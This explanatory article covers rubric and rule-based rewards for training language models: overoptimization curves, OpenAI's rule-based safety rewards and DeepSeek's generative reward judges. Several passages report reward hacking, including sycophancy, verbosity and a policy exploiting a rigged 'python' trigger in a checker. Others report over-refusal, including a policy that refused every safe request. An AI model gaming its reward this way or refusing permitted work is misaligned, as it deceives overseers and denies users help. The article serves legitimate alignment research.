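# What published rubric and rule-based reward training shows about long optimization

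## What rubric rewards are and what a test of long training requires

A rubric reward is a score, based on written criteria, that is used to train a language model. For a question about a painkiller, the criteria might be "gives a safe daily limit" and "warns against combining it with alcohol". A second language model, the judge, checks each answer against the list. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets, which training aims to increase. Developers adopted rubric rewards for work that no program can check, such as medical advice, long-form writing or the tone of a refusal. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: the criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, a judge can check each one separately, and another judge could repeat the check.

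Any such score is a proxy for quality. Long training against earlier learned reward models often raised the score while the answers got worse. Many developers expect written criteria to hold up better. Testing that expectation requires some knowledge of how the training works and which measurements would reveal the same failure.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, it receives a batch of prompts and writes several answers to each one. A reward function scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each adjustment is a step, and one pass through all the prompts is an epoch. The policy learns only from the scores and doesn't need to see a correct answer, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer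 intended it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur in the published work. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. An answer that earns more than the predicted reward has a positive advantage and becomes more probable. PPO also limits the size of each update, typically by removing any gain from moving a choice's probability more than about 20% up or down. Because that limit applies to each update separately, the policy can still change a lot over thousands of steps.

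Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer competes with the others in its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Take four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Now take four answers with rewards of 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88. The advantages are exactly the same. This matters for long runs. Late in training, when nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, a difference of 0.02 pushes the policy as hard as a difference of 0.5 did at the start, and if the judge gave those 0.02 points by mistake, the mistake gets the full push. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, make the general point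 that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, wrong answers included. (Some later variants leave out the division for other reasons.)

Both algorithms usually use a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, often the model that training started from. PPO users subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. This penalty is the most familiar example of an anchor, meaning any part of training that limits drift. A second reward can also act as an anchor, as can verifiable tasks or supervised examples in the training mix.

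### Three sources of reward, and two meanings of "rule-based"

A preference reward model is trained on pairs of answers. People, or sometimes another language model, pick the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. It can learn preferences that nobody has written down, but it outputs only a single score, without reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common criticism that such models rely on superficial features like length, formatting and annotators' quirks.

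A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite answer. A program compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the policy's code against unit tests. These checks can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most of these were rejected because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation.

A rubric reward is a score that a judge gives an answer by checking it against written criteria. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last, the reward is 7/10. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is formally a special case, a rubric with one criterion and an exact check. But programs that check answers tend to reject correct ones, while language models tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's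 review found that a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. False acceptances are more dangerous in training because the policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

The term "rule-based" can refer to checks by a program or judgments by a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese developer's reasoning model, a program checks whether the number in the box matches the correct answer, whether the code passes its test cases, and whether the reasoning is inside the right tags. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that gave the rule-based reward (RBR) its name, uses rules about yes-or-no statements describing an answer, such as "contains a short apology", and a language model estimates how likely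 each statement is to be true. DeepSeek's long training on rule-based rewards is therefore not evidence for OpenAI's RBR, which depends on a neural judge. DeepSeek chose program checks for reasoning tasks because it had found neural reward models prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not make answers better.

### Overoptimization in learned reward models

Researchers had often seen scores rise while quality fell, but human labels cost too much for them to measure this carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO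 against one of the small models and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers. The small model's score, which drives training, is the proxy score, and the gold model's score is a reference score used only for evaluation.

The proxy score went on rising. The reference score rose, peaked and fell. Training past that peak is overoptimization. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the reference score fits the curve

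R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a determines the early gain and b determines how quickly the gain erodes. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1 and b = 0.3. The reference score rises to 2.6 at d = 5 and peaks at about 3.1 when d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3. It falls to 2.0 at d = 20, and at about d = 28 the policy is back to its starting quality. The proxy score does not show when the reference score starts to fall.

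Several other findings bear on long runs. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled the distance d. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement along the curve but did not raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

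They also calculated what should happen if developers replace the reward model during training. If the run has k stages of equal length, each with a new reward model, the final score rises by b × d × log k. In the invented example, two stages would raise the score at d = 20 from 2.0 to 6.2. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same across stages, but it explains the interest in rewards that change during training.

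Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) concluded that the gain attainable from preference data grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence adds no further gain, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. A rubric has no obvious counterpart to M, so the result gives no direct estimate of how far a policy can safely train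 against one.

DeepSeek also saw this problem in a large commercial system. The score from its helpfulness reward model rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*.

All of this evidence concerns learned reward models, not rubrics. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) have since found a similar rise and fall under rubric rewards.

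### Why written criteria looked safer

It was reasonable to expect rubrics to do better, because anyone can read them. If the policy starts to pad its answers, a developer can look for the criterion that rewards padding, whereas a preference reward model outputs only a number.

Narrow judgments are also easier than broad ones. Mu and colleagues observed that language models were more accurate when deciding one specific thing, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating an answer against a long policy document. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers to medical questions. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges gained the most. But the worse answer in each pair was a deliberately damaged copy of the good one, so the test doesn't cover the case that matters for long training, where answers come from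 a policy that has spent hundreds of steps learning what the judge scores highly.

Written rules are also quicker to fix than human comparison data. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favored responses that gave people in distress a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people outside the US. Correcting this in human comparisons often means collecting or relabeling data, while a developer using written rules can change a line and refit a small set of weights.

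Training optimizes the judge's verdict on the rubric. The judge can misapply a criterion, and even a correctly applied rubric can miss what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues add that the same criteria usually count at every training step. Many are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary earns those points on every such prompt, whatever the content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the known exploits.

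A more accurate judge helps, but the error rate is a poor guide to the risk. A policy can learn to cause errors that depend on how an answer is worded, but not random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on each kind of error. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the other, Egashira and colleagues rigged the checker on a set of arithmetic tasks to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy found the trigger, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and neither experiment used a rubric. The distinction still matters for rubric rewards because a language model judge's errors often depend on wording.

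### Four questions for a training report

A developer's statement that a rubric reward "worked" can describe very different situations. Four questions sort them out.

1. How much of the reward came from the rubric? OpenAI added its RBR to the score of a preference reward model, and other developers mix in verifiable tasks. If such a run stays healthy, the credit may belong to the other part of the reward.

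2. How long was the run, in steps, epochs or KL divergence? These units can give quite different impressions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained on program checks, ran for 10,400 steps, but that came to only 1.6 epochs, so the policy met each question once or twice. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five epochs, which gave their policy five chances at each prompt's rubric. KL divergence connects most directly to the curve above, but Gao and colleagues advise against comparing it across algorithms, because some changes to a policy add a lot of KL divergence and do nothing to quality, while small, well-aimed ones can change behavior a great deal.

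3. Did anyone measure quality at several checkpoints, with something outside the training loop? In the invented example, the reference score is about 2.6 at d = 5 and again at about d = 17. The first policy is still improving and the second has been getting worse for some time. A comparison of the finished model with the starting model would show the same healthy gain for both.

4. Which anchors or reward updates were present, and did anyone take them out to see what happened? The details matter here. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty held the policy near a recent version of itself and not near the start. DeepSeek did run a proper removal test on a different component, a reward for sticking to one language. When it trained a smaller model without that reward, the model drifted into mixing languages;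 with it, the language stayed consistent. Without a test of this kind, a stable run could owe its stability to the rubric, to the anchor, or simply to stopping early.

### How independent is the quality measure?

The third question depends on what counts as "outside". The options run from the least independent to the most:

1. The training judge with the training rubric, on new prompts. This shows whether the policy's habits carry over to other questions. It cannot show whether the habits are good ones.
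2. A stronger judge with the same rubric. This catches cases where the training judge gave credit that the answer had not earned, but it misses everything the rubric leaves out.
3. A different rubric, ideally by other authors. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria by physicians, often plays this part. If the training judge also does the scoring, its mistakes come along.
4. A judge with no rubric, which compares answers on overall quality. This can notice padding or false claims that no criterion mentions, though the judge brings its own tastes.
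5. People, preferably experts in the subject. They are the closest thing to the real target, and the most expensive.

Tests with known answers, such as the Codeforces results that alerted DeepSeek, are separate from this ranking. They don't rely on a judge, but they measure only the skills for which such tests exist.

Mahmoud and colleagues used the first four measures on their policies and had people check the judges. Their stronger judge was a panel of three models from different companies. Measured against human experts in medicine and science, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Those scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the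 same mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that human labelers also make mistakes, sometimes choosing an answer that only appears to do what they want.

Since every judge has some bias, the size of the gap between the proxy score and the reference score proves little. A lenient training judge will produce a large gap from the start of training. Yang and colleagues scored their policies with two judges every 20 steps and looked at the direction of the curves instead. A fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down, but it cannot make the reference score fall while the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that this argument could fail if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy's style changes, so they also looked at which criteria the training judge was over-crediting and how the answers had changed.

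## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety behavior

A chatbot can mishandle safety by complying with a harmful request, such as one for malware, or by refusing a harmless one. One of OpenAI's experimental policies refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Mu and colleagues describe the rule-based reward (RBR) that OpenAI developed to reduce both errors. The RBR adds safety judgments to a preference reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests.

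### From written rules to a reward

The method starts from two sets of written rules, called the content policy and the behavior policy. The content policy sorts users' requests into categories in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns each category one of three kinds of response. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for a suicide method should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's distress and encourages them to seek help but withholds the method. The model should comply with safe requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful message.

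Mu and colleagues broke the behavior policy into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, which they call propositions. Some concern content ("contains disallowed content") and others tone ("uses language that is insulting"). Which ones should be true depends on the request. For instance, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, while a hard refusal should not.

For each statement, the judge takes the prompt, the answer and a set of instructions with examples, and outputs yes or no. The reward uses the probability the judge assigns to "yes" rather than the output itself, so a 60% probability that the answer contains an apology counts as 0.6.

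Each answer also gets a probability for each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable but free of disallowed content, illogical, and disallowed. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities for the statements that define it, rescaled so that the five class probabilities sum to 1. An answer therefore scores high on "ideal" only if it probably has every required element and none of the undesirable ones.

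The statement and class probabilities together are the features, written φ₁ to φ_N. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that deserve an answer. The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_pref(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

R_pref is the score from the preference reward model, and each weight w determines how much its feature adds or subtracts.

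The weights come from comparisons of synthetic answers. For each safety prompt, a language model wrote four answers to order. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. The written rules already determine how the four should rank, so nobody had to rank them by hand. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the fitting procedure minimizes

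max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

This hinge loss falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point, so making a weight larger than the ranking requires does not reduce the loss.

The added term can reverse a wrong ranking. In an invented example with three answers to a request for malware, the weights are +1 for refusing, −1.5 for a judgmental tone and −2 for disallowed content.

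| Answer (invented numbers) | Preference score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 1.8 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Working malware | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The preference score ranks the malware first and the plain refusal last, a plausible mistake for a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. The total ranks them correctly, with each answer exactly 1 point above the next, so the hinge loss is zero.

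Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

Every feature in the formula lies between 0 and 1, so the added term has a maximum. Once the policy reliably writes plain refusals, it has little more to gain from the rules. In the example, raising the judge's confidence in a refusal from 0.97 to 0.99 adds only 0.02 to the reward, and PPO, unlike GRPO, does not magnify such small differences. Late in a long run, most of the remaining differences in reward would probably come from the preference model, the part of the reward already known to suffer from overoptimization.

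### How accurate was the judge?

Researchers at OpenAI labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the judge's instructions. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its size. Its average accuracy across all the statements was 43.8% for the smallest of four models, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the instructions on answers from the set used to measure accuracy.

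The averages hide large differences in accuracy between statements. The second-largest judge was right 97.7% of the time about threatening language but only 10.1% of the time about whether an answer added anything to a brief refusal. The largest judge's lowest accuracy was 82.9%, on whether an answer was complete and accurate. That is one of the broadest statements in the set, so the result is consistent with the argument for narrow judgments.

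Mu and colleagues trained a smaller policy with each of the four judges. Safety barely changed, but the policies trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests. The reward's errors help explain why, because with the smallest judge they were concentrated on safe requests. That reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons for safe requests, against 5.2% for requests that called for a hard refusal. With the largest judge, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%.

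Even the low error rates warrant some caution, because OpenAI had used the same rules, along with other automatic filters, to check that each synthetic answer had the intended flaws. An answer that confused the judge was therefore less likely to enter the test.

### Results against human safety data

The main experiment compared three large policies, all trained using PPO and OpenAI's helpfulness data. The first received no safety data. For the second, annotators who knew the written rules collected four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added these ratings to the preference reward model's training data. The third used the RBR.

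Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. Their set contained 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal. A separate test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, was one of the checkers in that test. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which is low if either is low.

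| Large policy | Not unsafe (people) | Not over-refusing (people) | F1 (people) | Safe on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| With the RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The policy trained with the RBR did better than the one trained with human safety data only because it refused fewer safe requests. The human-data policy gave no unsafe answers in the human evaluation, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words (such as how to "kill" a Python process), the human-data policy complied 95.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the RBR policy.

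The RBR's lead over helpfulness data alone is less certain in the human evaluation, at 1.3 points on F1 with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The results are clearer on WildChat, where the RBR made the policy much safer than helpfulness data alone did, and human safety data made it safer still.

The WildChat results can also be used to check the training judge. There, 96.0% of the policy's answers passed under the RBR's own statement about disallowed content, 95.9% under OpenAI's moderation model and 95.2% under Llama Guard 2. The judges may still disagree about individual answers, but the similar totals give no sign that the policy learned to get disallowed content past the training judge. The policy also lost little general ability, scoring at most 1.5 points below the policy trained only on helpfulness data on each of four standard benchmarks.

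### The reward model that taught the policy to refuse everything

The human-data policy in that comparison was OpenAI's second attempt. The first had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation.

The cause was a gap in the comparison data. OpenAI had asked annotators for varied answers to each prompt but had not specified how often the bad answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had such an example, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The preference reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as high as a helpful answer, and the policy learned to refuse. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause this failure. To fix it, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt with a refusal from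 a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model and the policy.

Mu and colleagues argue that RBRs avoid this failure because no reward model has to infer the rules from examples. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the judge detects the refusal and the reward drops at once. This argument is persuasive for over-refusal because OpenAI had written a rule against it. The rules would not penalize bad behavior they don't cover, so only the preference model could discourage it.

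The researchers found the over-refusal only after PPO had finished. Testing for it at earlier checkpoints could have revealed it sooner, but the safety score alone would have kept improving.

### Removing parts of the reward and strengthening others

Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time, using a smaller policy trained with about 0.5% of the large one's compute. The raw results are in an appendix table in which two column headings appear to be swapped for most rows. As printed, the smaller policy with human safety data avoided over-refusal 99.3% of the time and unsafe answers only 75.3% of the time. This contradicts both the paper's description and the automated results for the large version, which avoided unsafe answers 99.0% of the time and over-refusal 84.4% of the time. Swapping the headings resolves the conflict and reproduces the 16-point improvement in over-refusal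 that Mu and colleagues report from adding the RBR to the reward model with human safety data. Two rows about outdated safety data fit the headings as printed, so the error may not affect the whole table.

With the headings exchanged, the most relevant results are these:

| Reward on safety prompts (smaller policy) | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
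| Preference score and fitted RBR | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| RBR only | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Preference score only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Preference score and hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Preference score and hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

All five policies started from supervised training that included examples of ideal answers to safety prompts.

Mu and colleagues came closest to training on a rubric reward alone when they removed the preference score from safety prompts, but that score still supplied the reward on all non-safety prompts. Removing it made little difference. Over-refusal rose by 2.4 points, which is not far outside the noise.

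Removing the RBR had a much larger effect on style. After supervised training, 56.2% of hard refusals already had the ideal style, but PPO with the preference score alone reduced that to zero. The rules preserved a refusal style that would have been lost by optimizing only the preference score.

The hand-set weights apply only to the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with flaws of style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. Mu and colleagues call these weights "underoptimized" and the same weights multiplied by ten "overoptimized". Both terms refer to the strength of the rules in the reward, not to training past a peak in quality. With the stronger weights, the policy gave fewer unsafe answers but refused 12.3% of safe requests, about twice the rate with fitted weights. Too much weight on written rules can therefore make a policy overly cautious without any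 extra training time.

### How far the training went

OpenAI didn't optimize against the RBR for long in these experiments. In the main runs, the policy trained for one epoch on 5,871 of roughly 6,700 safety prompts. Mu and colleagues list the data, reward and model size for each experiment, but they don't report the number of steps or the KL divergence. Without those, readers can't place the runs on the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

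The paper also doesn't plot quality over training. Each reported score is an average over five checkpoints near the end of the run. Averaging is sensible given how much results vary between checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether quality was rising or falling across those five.

The nearest substitute is an experiment that used RBRs to train separate policies on different shares of the safety prompts. Policies trained on more of the prompts were safer and had better refusal style, but they over-refused slightly more. The largest share was 100%, or one full pass, so the experiment does not show the effect of further passes.

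Other parts of the training setup also constrained the policy. The preference score stayed in the reward, the policy had learned from supervised examples of good answers, and the training mix included ordinary helpful prompts. OpenAI tested removing the preference score on safety prompts and removing the supervised safety examples. Without those examples, over-refusal rose from 6.3% to 11.2% of safe requests. None of these tests involved a longer run. The reward also did not change as the policy learned. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, describes the judge as a fixed language model.

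At the end of training, blind human ratings and an outside classifier gave good evidence that a short run with these anchors had produced a well-behaved policy. The experiments don't show whether the RBR would remain reliable if the policy kept training against it.

Mu and colleagues state that the method suits behavior that developers can divide into explicit rules that are easy to judge, and that it would be harder to apply to a task such as writing a high-quality essay. For essays, they suggest using rules to enforce simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to cover qualities like coherence. Hard refusals are especially easy to judge with a rubric because they are only a sentence or two long and their wording is nearly fixed. An answer that satisfies the rules is therefore almost certain to be a good refusal. Long medical answers have no such fixed form, so success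 with refusals is weak evidence about rubrics for open-ended work.

### Production use and later safety training

OpenAI was using an earlier version of the method when it launched GPT-4 in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 itself judged each answer against a human-written rubric by choosing one lettered description, such as a refusal in the desired style or a response with disallowed content. That choice determined an extra PPO reward on a subset of prompts. OpenAI calculated the weights so that this reward would overcome unwanted tendencies in the preference reward model, and also rewrote some of that model's conflicting training data.

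OpenAI later said it had used RBRs in its safety training since the GPT-4 launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in future models. This is good evidence that the company found RBRs practical, but not evidence about long optimization, because neither description of the method gives the length of a production run.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later method, developed for its o-series reasoning models, that uses written safety rules differently. Training begins with supervised examples in which the model's reasoning refers to the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the same rules.

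For GPT-5, OpenAI changed how safety and helpfulness combine. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced the sum with a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. With invented numbers, a detailed but dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a reward of 0.09, while a safe partial answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.5. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas in the RBR's sum a high enough preference score can outweigh a safety penalty. A bare refusal also gets little reward under multiplication because it isn't very helpful.

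Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for a model with refusal training. The reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. These ratings are an independent measure of quality, but they cover only the finished models.

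OpenAI has also extended the idea from safety rules to general traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a baseline trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. Extra training alone therefore cannot explain the gains, but this comparison doesn't establish whether they would grow, level off or reverse in a longer run. OpenAI's announcements of deliberative alignment and the trait training, and its paper on safe completions, include no step counts, KL divergences or curves of quality over training.

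## DeepSeek's generative reward models

OpenAI's researchers wrote their safety rules by hand, which is practical when good answers to a type of request are much alike. Nobody can write all the criteria in advance for every kind of request, so in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes its own criteria for each request. It is a generative reward model, meaning that it writes a critique and takes the score from it. The main version has 27 billion parameters and is based on Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

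### How the judge scores an answer

The judge receives a request and one or more answers. Its instructions contain four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. It adds weighted criteria, which the paper calls principles, for the particular request. It then critiques the answers and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

One test request was for a review of behavioral neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. The judge weighted the depth of the analogies at 30%, coverage of the core material at 30%, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, a ranking that matched the benchmark's label. A preference reward model trained from the same base model chose the other answer.

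The judge reads the answers before it writes the principles. Liu and colleagues wanted the principles to adapt to what was being judged, but in training this could let a policy influence its own grading. An answer full of vivid metaphors might lead the judge to give metaphors more weight. The paper doesn't test for this.

### Do self-written criteria help?

Before training the judge, the researchers tested whether principles helped existing models. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test item four times and scored the answers with them, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct choice. They then compared judging with no principles, with principles the judge wrote itself, and with the principles they had kept. They ran this comparison on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as a required format.

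| Judge and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles did not help GPT-4o, but they helped the weaker Gemma on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped both models on both tests. However, the filter used the benchmark's own labels, so part of the gain may come from selecting principles that fit those labels.

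A later experiment, which avoids that problem, gave GPT-4o principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM. GPT-4o scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly better than with the filtered set. This suggests that a model can learn to write useful criteria and that other judges can benefit from them.

### Training the judge

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, trains the judge on example judgments. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments for each set of answers in a collection of preference data. The researchers discarded judgments that disagreed with the known preference, and they dropped sets as too easy if the model judged them correctly all three times. The model rarely found the right answer for some sets, so the researchers also collected judgments after telling it which answer was best. With this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially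 on reasoning tasks. The final mix had 186,000 judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge itself as the policy. For each set of two or more answers, the reward is

+1 if the known best answer gets a higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise.

For a single answer, the score must match a known label of correct or incorrect to earn the reward. A program compares the two, and Liu and colleagues call this reward "rule-based".

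The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the critique, so a correct choice with a poor explanation earns the full +1. It also doesn't depend on the order of the answers below the best one. If the true order of three answers is A, B, C, scores of 9, 8 and 2 earn the same reward as scores of 9, 2 and 8. A policy trained with GRPO would learn from all three scores, even though this reward doesn't train the reward model to order the lower two correctly.

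The researchers tried KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 when training the judge, and the largest was the most stable. *DeepSeek-R1* used a much smaller coefficient, 0.001. When the penalty was too small, the judge's performance collapsed on some test subsets, including ordinary chat and harmlessness. The judge trained for only 900 steps against known labels, so drift can be a problem even in a short run where the reward doesn't come from another model.

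Both training stages improved the judge. It averaged 68.8 on the benchmarks described below after fine-tuning alone, and 69.9 after reinforcement learning. Without the principles, the trained judge scored 67.5.

### Voting and filtering the votes

DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles and critiques each time it judges the same answers, so Liu and colleagues sample several judgments and add up the scores. Repeated sampling wouldn't help a preference reward model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Each DeepSeek-GRM score runs from 1 to 10, so the total over k samples ranges from k to 10k, which allows finer distinctions than a single score. They also shuffle the answers before each sample so that the order doesn't favor one of them.

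One of their examples concerns two JavaScript programs that list a number sequence, of which only the second is correct. Three samples gave the programs these scores:

| Sample | First program | Second program | Filter's score for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The correct program wins, although the judgment in sample 1 wrongly found a mistake in it.

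The last column comes from a second model, the meta reward model, which reads a judgment and gives it a single score for how likely it is to be correct. It learned from judgments labeled right or wrong according to the known preferences. In the main experiments, only the higher-scored half of the judgments count toward the total. In this example, the meta reward model gives the judgment with the mistake by far the lowest score.

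### Results on the benchmarks

In the main tests, a judge picks the best answer from a set. Reward Bench covers chat, reasoning and safety. PPE has one part based on people's preferences and another based on tasks with known answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The preference reward model in the table has the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and was trained on largely the same preference data.

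| Judge | Reward Bench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Preference reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
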